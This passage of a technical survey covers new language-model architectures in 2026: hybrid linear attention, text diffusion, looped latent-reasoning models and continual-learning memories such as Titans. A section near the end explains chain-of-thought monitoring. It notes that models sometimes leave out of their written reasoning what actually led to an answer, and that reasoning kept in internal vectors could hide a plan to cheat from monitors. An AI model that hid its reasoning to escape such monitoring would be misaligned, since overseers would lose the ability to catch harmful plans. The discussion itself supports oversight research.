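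Moonshot concedes in its release post (Kimi, 2026) that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but reports that K3 consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best models. Nobody has trained a transformer of the same size to compare with K3, so it is impossible to say whether linear attention made K3 worse. Moonshot also estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as the earlier Kimi K2, but this gain combines the effects of new attention layers, a sparser mixture of experts, better data and several other changes. The 1% gap in loss between the small models suggests that linear attention accounts for a minor part of it.

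The effect on memory is easier to isolate. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 GB for its key-value cache. If each of its 93 layers stored as much as one of the 24 ordinary layers does, it would need about 107 GB.

Sun was right about prefix caching. *Kimi Linear* had said that the new layers would fit existing software without changes to caching, but for K3 Moonshot had to write a new implementation, which it contributed to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The work was worthwhile because Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens but $0.30 for those already in the cache, and in coding work more than 90% of the input is cached. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million tokens, so a customer would pay about five times as much without prefix caching.

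The recurrent state can also be compressed. Wan and colleagues found that the state for one conversation takes up about 51 MB in Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights, and 144 MB in IBM's larger Granite 4.0 H-Small. A server handling hundreds of conversations needs a separate state for each. Most of the information in a state lies along a few directions, so they projected each state onto those directions and stored only a quarter as many numbers. With the more careful of their two methods, Olmo Hybrid's average accuracy on six retrieval and question-answering tasks rose slightly, from 60.1% to 61.6%. With the simpler method, Granite generated up to twice as many tokens per second.

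### Qwen and Olmo Hybrid

Alibaba adopted a similar design before Kimi Linear appeared. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, combined Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention. Alibaba then used the combination throughout the Qwen3.5 family, which runs from under a billion weights to 397 billion, and kept it for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 ordinary attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio that Moonshot uses.

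The smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 18 linear layers and 6 ordinary ones, needs both kinds, although a hybrid could in principle rely on just one. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested this in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* by switching off each kind in turn. Without the linear layers, the model's score on MMLU fell from 49% to 25%, which is what guessing would give, and without the ordinary layers it fell to 21%. Its score on arithmetic problems fell from 35% to zero in both cases.

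The experiment gives less evidence about which kind of layer is more important. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the linear layers and to 625 without the ordinary ones, but the first test removed three times as many layers, along with their feed-forward parts. Removing 18 layers at random did even more damage. Borobia and colleagues also cite a study of 72 small models by Wang and colleagues, who found that three to six linear layers per ordinary layer were enough to match a transformer's recall. The linear layers that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid.

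Qwen3.5 is a poor test of the architecture because it came out nine months after Qwen3 and may differ in its data and training. Comparing Ai2's Olmo Hybrid with its transformer, Olmo 3, is a better test. Both have 7 billion weights, and Ai2 trained the hybrid from scratch with the same data recipe. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the hybrid did slightly but consistently better on multilingual benchmarks. It also cites Ai2's own paper as showing that mixing the two kinds of layer can make pretraining more efficient than using either kind alone.

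Olmo Hybrid replaces three of every four attention layers with a variant of Gated DeltaNet whose state can change sign, much as Mamba-3's can rotate. Ai2 compares it with Olmo 3, a transformer that already uses sliding-window attention in three of every four layers. The comparison therefore shows that recurrent layers work better alongside full attention than sliding-window layers do, at least at 7 billion weights. It doesn't show that they beat a transformer in which every layer can see the whole text.

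### Long texts and other languages

Most published comparisons use English text, and hybrids behave differently elsewhere. Tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces, so the same document is longer for the model. In Yoruba, Qwen3.5 needs 2.6 times as many tokens as in English. Bandarkar and colleagues tested two small Granite models that IBM had trained on the same data recipe. One has ordinary attention in all layers, and the other has it in only 4 of 40, with Mamba-2 in the rest. The models had to find specific items in long texts (accuracy in %):

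| Length in tokens | Transformer, English | Hybrid, English | Transformer, ten other languages | Hybrid, ten other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80.4 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| 32,000 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| 64,000 | 47.2 | 61.6 | 38.1 | 34.9 |

The hybrid started behind but lost accuracy more slowly. By 32,000 tokens it was ahead in English, and in the other languages its deficit had shrunk from 19 points to 3. This is surprising, because a recurrent state of fixed size should degrade more than attention as the text grows. Irrelevant tokens may accumulate for attention too. The result may also be peculiar to these small models, since both were inaccurate at 64,000 tokens.

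The hybrid finished the 64,000-token tests in 13.5 hours, compared with 61.5 for the transformer. On a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, Qwen3.5 completed 25 of 40 tests at 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3, its predecessor with ordinary attention, ran out of memory on all but one.

Bandarkar and colleagues also questioned the usual order of layers, in which several recurrent layers come before the first ordinary attention layer. When they trained hybrids to imitate a transformer on multilingual data, four other arrangements, all beginning with an ordinary attention layer, learned faster than the usual one, by up to 2.5 times. They present this as a theory about multilingual models, because imitating a trained transformer is quite different from pretraining from scratch. But if moving one layer matters this much, the hybrids on the market are probably not yet well optimized.

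### What the newest open models use

A 2025 survey by Fichtl and colleagues found that the top ten models were all transformers. The leading Chinese developers have since taken different routes, as shown in the table below. The details come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and the last column converts his per-token cache sizes to totals for a text of a million tokens.

| Model and 2026 release | Total weights | Linear layers | Other attention layers | Key-value cache |
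|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 (June) | 428 billion | None | 57 sparse, 3 ordinary | 123 GB |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 ordinary | 28 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 27 billion | 48 | 16 ordinary | 66 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) | 125 billion, plus lookup tables | 36 | 12 sparse | 25 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 320 billion | 34 | 11 sparse | 12 GB |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (October) | 560 billion | 63 | 9 ordinary | 10 GB |
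| MiniMax M3.1-Flash (October) | 428 billion | None | 60 sparse | 123 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 sparse | 34 GB |
| GLM-5.4 (November) | about 750 billion | None | 78 sparse, 28 of which run twice | about 95 GB |

Z.ai uses Kimi Delta Attention in GLM-5.3-Flash but has no linear layers in the larger GLM-5.4. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, calls the Flash model a "super hybrid" because it combines linear attention with sparse attention, so that even the layers that look up single tokens need less compute than usual. The Ling models switched from Lightning Attention, the kind MiniMax had used, to Kimi Delta Attention between versions 2.6 and 3.0. This is some evidence that MiniMax's problem came partly from the kind of linear attention it used.

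A model can also shrink its cache without linear attention. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has no linear layers, compresses its stored tokens, and this reduces the growing part of its cache to about 3 GB at a million tokens.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms used across 138 entries in his gallery. Of these, 23 are hybrids with linear attention and 8 more combine attention with Mamba layers, together making up 22% of the entries. By comparison, 46 entries mix sliding windows with longer-range layers. Only one entry, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers.

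The gallery goes back several years, so it understates recent adoption. Of the 48 models that Raschka dates between July 1 and November 23, 2026, 16 are hybrids with recurrent or linear-attention layers. This share is rough because he decides what to include and some entries are closely related. For example, K3.1 Pro and Fireworks' Ember-1 are further-trained versions of Kimi K3, and two others started from Qwen models. The gallery also covers only models whose developers publish the design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say which layers their leading models use, so hybrids could be common or absent among the best models.

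The evidence from open models suggests that the transformer is absorbing linear attention rather than being displaced by it. Kimi K3 still alternates attention and feed-forward layers like a transformer, uses a mixture of experts, and keeps ordinary attention in about every fourth layer. Moonshot presented Kimi Linear as a drop-in replacement for ordinary attention, not as a new kind of model. But linear attention is no longer a minor part of the design, since three quarters of K3's attention layers are recurrent.

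Ordinary attention is becoming less common even in the layers that had kept it. Moonshot's main architectural change from K3 to K3.1 Pro was to make the last 24 ordinary layers sparse, so that a learned index in each layer picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for every new one. GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M3.1-Flash also have no layer that attends to the full text. All three models still store keys and values for individual tokens and use a softmax to choose among them, as every leading open model has done so far.

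## Text diffusion and looped models

Hybrids such as Kimi K3 store text differently from an ordinary transformer, but they still write one token at a time, and nearly all of them send each token once through a fixed stack of layers. Text diffusion models instead draft many tokens together and revise them over several passes. Looped models run the same layers repeatedly before answering. Both approaches have become more attractive since models began to reason by writing thousands of intermediate tokens, because users have to wait for and pay for each one.

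### How text diffusion writes a sentence

A text diffusion model learns by repairing damaged text. In the simplest version, masked diffusion, the training program picks a random masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a passage with probability t. The network then guesses the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that this is almost how Google trained BERT. The main difference is the random rate, which trains the model on passages with anywhere from one hidden token to all of them hidden, so it can start from nothing and fill in a text gradually. The program divides each passage's loss by t so that lightly masked passages don't count for less. The average of these weighted losses is an upper limit on the model's ordinary loss, so researchers can compare it with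 a transformer's loss.

Suppose the model has to answer a question about a stall at the market, and the answer is six tokens long. On each pass it guesses every missing token at once but keeps only the guesses it is most confident about:

| Pass | Text after the pass | Why these tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | |
| 1 | □ □ □ at the market | The question mentioned the market |
| 2 | she □ bread at the market | Bread is a likely thing to sell there |
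| 3 | she sells bread at the market | "She" settles the form of the verb |

An ordinary model would need six passes for this sentence. Filling every gap in one pass would be faster still, but the guesses would clash. If "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely, the model gives "she" and "they" a 50% probability each, and does the same for "sells" and "sell". It draws the two words independently, so half of its sentences are "she sell" or "they sells". Using more passes reduces the clashes but takes longer, and the operator can choose how many to run.

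Plain masking has another weakness: the model never revises a token once it has filled it in. Some systems therefore mask a few finished tokens again so the model can predict them again. Others use random words instead of masks, so the model starts from six random tokens rather than six blanks and can change any of them on any pass.

Most systems also generate text in blocks, because the number of gaps a diffusion model fills has to be set in advance. They finish one block, store its keys and values in the usual cache, and start the next. The text still grows from left to right, but in steps of dozens or hundreds of tokens.

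### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion in 2025 and has kept it proprietary. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open successor with 25.2 billion weights, of which it uses 3.8 billion per token. DeepMind made this model by retraining its transformer Gemma 4 on less than 10% as many tokens as the original training used.

DiffusionGemma starts each block with 256 random tokens. On every pass, it produces a probability distribution for each position and ranks the positions from most to least certain. It accepts tokens in that order until their combined uncertainty reaches a fixed limit, then replaces the rest with new random tokens. It stops when its best guesses stay the same for two passes in a row and almost no uncertainty remains, or after 48 passes. On average, a block takes about 12 passes. Code takes fewer than ordinary prose, and hard coding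 problems take more than easy ones.

The model produces about 20 tokens per pass. A pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as much chip time as a pass over one, because a chip writing a single token mostly waits for data from memory, a bottleneck the Mamba-3 paper also describes. Part of the extra time comes from the mixture of experts, since the chip has to load about 84 experts per layer for a block of 256 tokens but only 8 for a single token. At 13.56 milliseconds per pass, the model writes roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100.

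DeepMind compared it with Gemma 4, the openly available diffusion model LLaDA 2.1 Flash, and Mercury 2 from the startup Inception. The models were set to reason before answering, except for LLaDA, which has no separate setting for reasoning.

| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
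| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 98.2 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |

The speeds are not strictly comparable. Gemma 4 ran with a small drafting model that proposes the next few tokens, LLaDA ran on eight newer chips, and DeepMind estimated Mercury 2's speed through a public service.

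The second column is the most informative because DiffusionGemma can also write like an ordinary transformer, which allows a comparison with the same weights. Writing by diffusion scores 15 points lower on AIME and 2 to 7 points lower on the other tests, but the user gets an answer much sooner. Over seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma averaged 4,001 tokens per answer, which takes about 2.7 seconds at these speeds, while Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens, which takes about 24 seconds. Part of the time saved comes from shorter reasoning, which DeepMind lists among the model's limitations.

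Much of the speed came from a late stage of training. After the initial retraining, the model did well with many passes but got stuck repeating itself when limited to 48. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while also teaching the model to finish in fewer passes. This raised its average on GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. The model still occasionally repeats a word over and over.

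The advantage also shrinks when many people share a chip, because an ordinary model can keep the chip busy by working on many conversations at once. Beyond about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produced more tokens in total. Diffusion is therefore better suited to products in which one person is waiting for a reply than to cheap bulk processing.

Working on a whole block at once can also improve the answer. DeepMind asked both models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 had to write a number first, so it wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then corrected the answer to −25. DiffusionGemma also favored −1 at first, but it was drafting the reasoning in the same block, and within five passes it changed the answer to −15 and then to −25. It cannot revise earlier blocks, so this benefit is limited to the current block.

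### Mercury and the question of scale

Inception sells diffusion models for uses such as voice assistants and live search. The company says Mercury 2, released in February 2026, generates 1,009 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and returns a complete reply in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash (The Decoder, *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*). DeepMind estimated 600 tokens a second through the public service, which is a better guide to the speed customers got. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, from September, reports 1,107 tokens a second and a 40% increase in what the company calls intelligence.

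Mercury 3 followed on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it has more than 40 times as many weights as the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens a second. Inception also reports that it beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. Those are OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast, cheap models, and both companies have stronger ones. One customer reports that Mercury 3 completed 50% of 50 web-navigation tasks, well ahead of a stronger OpenAI model, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

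Inception concludes that the scaling laws for ordinary language models also hold for diffusion. The growth of its own models supports this but doesn't show how much compute each gain requires. Kuleshov, who also works on Mercury, and his colleagues cite an estimate that diffusion models need 16 times more training compute than autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, to reach the same perplexity. They add that later studies have made diffusion training more efficient. Researchers were still examining the figure in October 2026, in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). A gap near that size would explain why Google started from a finished transformer.

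Most text diffusion systems replace one-token-at-a-time generation but keep the transformer. DiffusionGemma is a mixture-of-experts transformer whose weights load straight back into Gemma 4's design. Inception described the first Mercury models as transformers too, though it does not say what network Mercury 3 contains. Kuleshov and colleagues describe diffusion as a way to train and generate from any kind of network, and mention a version for DNA that uses a state space model.

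### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Rohan Anil, a former lead of pretraining for Gemini who co-founded the startup Core Automation, thinks the transformer is too shallow. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the company's founders, he is concerned with the number of consecutive steps between input and output. A transformer typically has between a few dozen and a hundred layers, and it has to produce a token after the last one, however hard the problem.

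Each locker in a row contains a slip with the number of another locker, and a model has to say where someone ends up after following 100 slips. They can't know which locker to open next until they read the current slip. If each layer follows one slip, a model with 60 layers must answer with 40 slips still to go. Some problems of this kind have shortcuts, such as combining slips in pairs, but the model has the same 60 layers for a problem with no shortcut.

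Chain of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, gets around the limit. The model can write "after 50 slips, locker 12" and go through all its layers again from there. Anil regards this as a patch, because the model has to write more tokens in sequence to get extra depth. The written tokens also carry little information. The key-value cache lets the next token reuse what layer 30 worked out, but only in the layers above it. To reach the first layer again, a result has to pass through the written token, which carries only about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each can hold 131,072 bits.

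A looped model instead sends the vector back through the same layers. If it runs a block of 20 layers three times, each token gets 60 layers of computation from 20 layers' worth of weights. It does as much arithmetic as a 60-layer model, but it has fewer weights to store and can run more loops on harder problems. People often call this latent reasoning because the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal vectors.

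Early looped models performed poorly, including the Universal Transformer in Google's 2021 test. Interest returned with reasoning models, and Z.ai now runs some layers in its large GLM-5.4 twice. Another approach, Coconut, feeds an ordinary transformer's last vector back in as its next input, in place of a written token. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, note that much of Coconut's gain on logic problems comes from its gradual training schedule, since control versions with the same schedule recovered most of it. They also cite theoretical work in which looping has an advantage when a problem has many branches to explore at once, while writing tokens is better for approximate counting and sampling.

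### Two tiny puzzle solvers

In 2025 two very small looped models did surprisingly well on puzzles that much larger models failed. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the startup Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights in two modules, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has about 7 million weights and replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. The network updates its internal state six times and its answer once. It does this three times per round for up to 16 rounds, so its two layers of weights produce up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers of computation.

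Much of the interest came from their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right.

| Puzzles solved | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Shortest path through a large maze | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
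| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 5% | 8% |

The 87% came from a version of TRM without attention, a design that works on a small grid of fixed size. The version with attention solved about 75% of the Sudokus.

HRM's creators credited its brain-inspired hierarchy for its performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested this claim and disagreed. HRM scored 32% on the foundation's hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 8 points lower than on the public ones. When the foundation replaced the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the model repeatedly improves its own earlier attempt, and especially from using that loop during training. TRM did better with the hierarchy removed, which is further evidence that the looping was useful and the hierarchy was not.

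These models are also much less general than a chatbot. Their ARC training includes many altered copies of the example pairs from the test puzzles, and each copy gets its own learned label. The final answer comes from a vote over the model's answers to the copies. Engdahl and colleagues, who work on a rival system, point out that the model therefore needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. This extra training helps explain the cost, which ARC Prize puts at $1.48 per task for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. A later version, HRM-Text, has a billion weights and handles language, with good results in reading and mathematics, so the approach may not be limited to puzzles.

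### Dragon Hatchling and the system in Live Science

Pathway, an AI company, wants to go further and remove both the written reasoning and the retraining. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that reasoning should not have to be verbal, and that people were "essentially gluing" chain of thought on top of transformers. In 2025 Pathway published Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, an architecture loosely inspired by the brain. It uses linear attention over a very large set of neurons, only some of which are active at a time, and stores information from its input in a recurrent state. BDH is related to the linear-attention layers in Kimi and Qwen, but it has no ordinary attention layers, which those models keep.

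Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 on a system that "costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model". That system is BDH-CQ, Dragon Hatchling's successor, with 150 million weights. It goes through an ARC puzzle's examples one after another and updates its recurrent state S after each, without changing any weights:

S(t) = U(S(t−1), example t)

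It then works on the new grid in a separate set of vectors, H, by applying the same function repeatedly while S stays fixed:

H(r+1) = F(H(r), S)

After the last loop, the model converts H into an answer. Engdahl and colleagues, most of whom work at Pathway, keep the exact form of U and F secret.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts allowed on each. Its score rose with more loops, from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. The company calculated a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 rented at $3 an hour. For comparison, it chose GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting, one of OpenAI's cheaper options, which scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. Luna cost 57 times as much per puzzle until OpenAI cut its price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to 11, the number in the headline.

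Even 11 is probably too high. Elsewhere in their paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 for the same 118 solved puzzles, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper than Luna. They also compare the rental cost of a chip with a retail price that has to cover OpenAI's other expenses and profit. Luna is a general-purpose model, whereas BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles and does nothing else. The audit they call independent reproduced the 29.5%, but both auditors are co-authors of the paper. The puzzles are also public, and HRM scored 8 points lower on hidden ones.

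The team also built new puzzles after training had ended and made them harder one step at a time. In one type, the model saw examples of two to four colored bars sorted by height, then had to sort a new set. It got nearly everything right with up to five bars, but solved only 8 of 24 grids with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. When the team added one eight-bar example to the puzzle, the model's score on a similar set of eight-bar grids rose from 0 to 13 of 24. Sorting more bars takes more steps, which looping should provide, yet the model did not learn a procedure that it could run for longer. It had no such trouble copying a pattern to more places or extending a line further.

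Engdahl and colleagues say that in early experiments the design followed transformer-like scaling laws from 1 billion to 600 billion weights, but they have not published the curves. Until they do, BDH-CQ is good evidence that a small specialized model can learn a puzzle's rule from examples and reason about it without words, but little evidence of how it would perform as a general language model.

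### Intern-S2-Mobius

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried latent reasoning in a much larger general model. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) starts from the premise that a transformer's feed-forward layers store most of its knowledge, and that each layer can use only its own store. Suppose a model has to say where a report's author was born. If it works out the author's name at layer 30 but the birthplace is stored at layer 10, the token has already passed the layer it needs. The model then has to output the name and start again from the first layer, unless it has also stored the birthplace in a later layer, which wastes weights.

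Mobius pools the feed-forward weights into one memory that every layer shares. The attention layers read from it repeatedly, refine the same vectors over a few layers at a time, and then produce several tokens at once. The design combines ideas from looped models and text diffusion. In large versions, the memory works like a mixture of experts.

In the cleaner of its two experiments, the laboratory trained a Mobius model and a transformer from scratch, each with 7 billion weights, on about a trillion tokens. Mobius reached the transformer's final MMLU score with 62.6% as much data, a 1.6-fold saving. That is close to the 1.4-fold saving Allen-Zhu measured for Canon layers, which are a much smaller change. The result rests on one pair of models and one benchmark. The team suspects that sharing avoids storing the same fact in several layers but has not shown this.

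In the other experiment, the team converted Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion weights, and trained it further. The converted model averaged 67.9 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 65.1 for the original, and answered almost four times faster overall. The speedup comes mainly from shorter reasoning. Individual passes are no faster, and a large shared memory makes them less efficient. On one linear algebra question, both models chose the right option, but the original wrote 2,364 tokens and the converted model wrote 516. Nearly half of the original's text repeated steps it had already completed.

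The comparison can't show that the architecture caused the saving. Mobius was trained on another trillion tokens, then given fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the team gives no sign that Qwen received the same. Mobius's average on three scientific benchmarks rose from 18 to 52, probably because of the new training material. Reinforcement learning can also shorten reasoning without a change of architecture, as it did in DiffusionGemma, whose answers became almost half as long. When Amazon's researchers gave a transformer the same extra training as its hybrid conversion, the hybrid's advantage in quality disappeared. Shanghai AI Laboratory would need to give Qwen the same extra training as Mobius to isolate the effect of the architecture.

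There is little outside evidence. SGLang's *Intern S2 Mobius*, a guide from an open-source project that runs language models, confirms that the model launches and responds to correctly formed requests on Nvidia's H200 chips, but gives no benchmark results for those setups. 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026) reports the team's own figure that Mobius did twice as well as a transformer on toy tasks that require combining separate facts. The weights are public, so others can check the speed, but the data savings are harder to check because that requires training two models from scratch.

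### Reasoning that people cannot read

Written reasoning helps people supervise a model, since a person or a monitoring program can read it and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or cause harm. In a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, Tomek Korbak and some forty other researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that models which reason in internal numbers may not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and that this safeguard would then be lost. BDH-CQ already outputs only a grid, so its developers had to find its weak points by designing puzzles and studying its mistakes. Mobius still writes out some reasoning, but a reader can't tell whether the missing text was repetition or has moved into the vectors. Text diffusion loses less of the safeguard, because DiffusionGemma writes its reasoning in words before it answers. It also carries some internal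 numbers from one pass to the next, but the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites two studies in which researchers could translate these reliably into readable tokens. Models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning what actually led them to an answer, but the text is still much easier to check than a list of 8,192 numbers.

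## Models that keep learning after training

BDH-CQ learns a puzzle's rule by updating a recurrent state, then starts from scratch on the next puzzle. The other designs covered so far don't retain what they learn after training either, because their weights also stay fixed. Continual learning means making lasting improvements after deployment without losing earlier skills. Google Research has proposed two designs, Titans and Hope, in which part of the network keeps changing while the model reads. The results so far come from fairly small models, and researchers disagree about whether lasting learning needs a new architecture.

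### Why a deployed transformer does not learn lastingly

When a user pastes a company's style guide into a chat, the model's answers follow it because the keys and values of the guide's tokens are in the cache. Researchers call this in-context learning. The learning is lost when the session ends and the program discards the cache, or sooner if the conversation outgrows the context window and the program has to shorten it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

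Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples, but it usually takes a lot of data and compute, and each update can damage something the model already knew. Suppose a tiny model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 4, and the model has learned this with both weights equal to 2. It is then trained only on task B, where the input (1, 0) should give 5. Since x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only w₁. Once w₁ reaches 5, the model gets task B right but gives 7 on task A.

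| Training | Weights | Task A (should be 4) | Task B (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Then task B only | (5, 2) | 7 | 5 |
| Both tasks together | (5, −1) | 4 | 5 |

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, but it forgot task A because the new training included no examples of task A to correct w₂ while w₁ changed. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but a large model would need examples of almost everything it knows. This is one reason labs tend to wait until the next big training run to add new knowledge.

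### How Titans memorizes a text

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a small neural network that keeps learning while the larger model processes its input. Yu Sun and colleagues had already used such a network as the state of a recurrent network, an approach they called test-time training. *Titans* adds better control over what the small network stores and forgets.

As in Kimi Linear, the memory should return a token's value v when given its key k, but here the memory is a neural network M instead of a single table. Its error is

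ℓ = |M(k) − v|²

The gradient of this error shows how to change each of M's weights to reduce the error. It is close to zero when M already predicts the value well and large when the token doesn't fit what M has stored, so the Titans paper treats it as a measure of surprise. Moving the weights a step against the gradient therefore stores unexpected tokens strongly and predictable ones hardly at all.

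Titans adds momentum and decay:

S(t) = η(t) S(t−1) − θ(t) ∇ℓ(t)

M(t) = (1 − α(t)) M(t−1) + S(t)

Here ∇ℓ(t) is the gradient for the current token and S is a running total of recent surprise. The layer computes the three gates from the current token. The gate θ sets how strongly that token counts, η sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and α sets how much of the old memory fades.

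Suppose one weight starts at 0 and should store the value 8 after a surprising token. With θ and η both at 0.5 and no decay, the first step moves the weight halfway, ignoring a constant factor of 2 in the gradient. The next two tokens don't involve this weight, but momentum keeps moving it toward 8. Then the topic changes, and the gates switch off the momentum and halve the stored value.

| Token | Gradient | S | Weight |
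|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising token | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Next token, same topic | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Next token, same topic | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| New topic (η = 0, α = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, so that the memory misses what follows. In the formula, though, the part carried over from earlier steps mostly repeats the earlier update, so it strengthens the memory of the surprising token more directly than the memory of the tokens after it.

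To look something up, the model runs M on a query without changing any weights. Pretraining sets M's starting weights, the gates, and the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Once the model is in use, only M's weights change, and they reset to their starting values for each new text.

If M were updated after every token, each step would have to wait for the previous one, as in an LSTM. Titans therefore divides the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from M's state at the start of the chunk. The momentum is a simple recurrence, which the chip can compute with the same kind of parallel scan that Mamba uses.

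### Tests of Titans

The Google team combined the memory with attention in three ways. "Memory as a context" looks up relevant information for each segment of text and puts it in front of the segment before attention runs. "Memory as a gate" runs the memory beside sliding-window attention and multiplies the results. "Memory as a layer" stacks the two, as most hybrids do, and was generally the weakest. This suggests that hybrids such as Kimi Linear may improve if they connect their layers differently.

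The models had 170 million to 760 million weights and trained on 15 to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the memory without attention averaged 51.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.6 for a transformer. Adding attention raised the score to 52.5, about one point above the best rival hybrid. The advantage was much larger in a test of finding one item in 16,000 tokens. On the hardest version of that test, the memory alone scored 80.6 and the memory-as-a-context version scored 95.2, while Mamba-2, DeltaNet and the earlier test-time training layer all scored zero.

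A small Titans model also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a benchmark that requires combining facts scattered through a very long document. It beat Llama 3.1 with retrieval (a search program that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt), although Llama had about 70 times as many weights. However, the team had fine-tuned Titans for the benchmark, while GPT-4 had no such training.

Accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6% when decay was removed from the memory, to 87.1% without momentum, and to 85.3% when a single matrix replaced the memory's deeper network.

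Titans' lead over the transformer later shrank from 2.9 points to 1.6. *Nested Learning*, by much of the same team, repeated the comparison after tuning the learning rate separately for each model and adding long documents to the training data. The transformer's average rose from 48.6 to 50.1, while Titans' barely changed.

Google did not release code with the Titans paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, had to fill in details the paper left out, such as the number of attention heads and whether the memory-as-a-context design is a layer that can be stacked. They tested their version at Sapienza University of Rome on news articles, film recommendations and electrical transformer temperatures.

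The memory did improve film recommendation, where a higher score means that the right film appears nearer the top of the list. The score was 0.34 with attention alone and 0.44 with the memory, though BERT4Rec, an established transformer for the task, still did slightly better at 0.45. Cutting the text into small chunks reduced accuracy, and the memory recovered most of the loss. Titans and an ordinary transformer both guessed about 5.5% of hidden words correctly, which is so low that neither model can have learned much about language.

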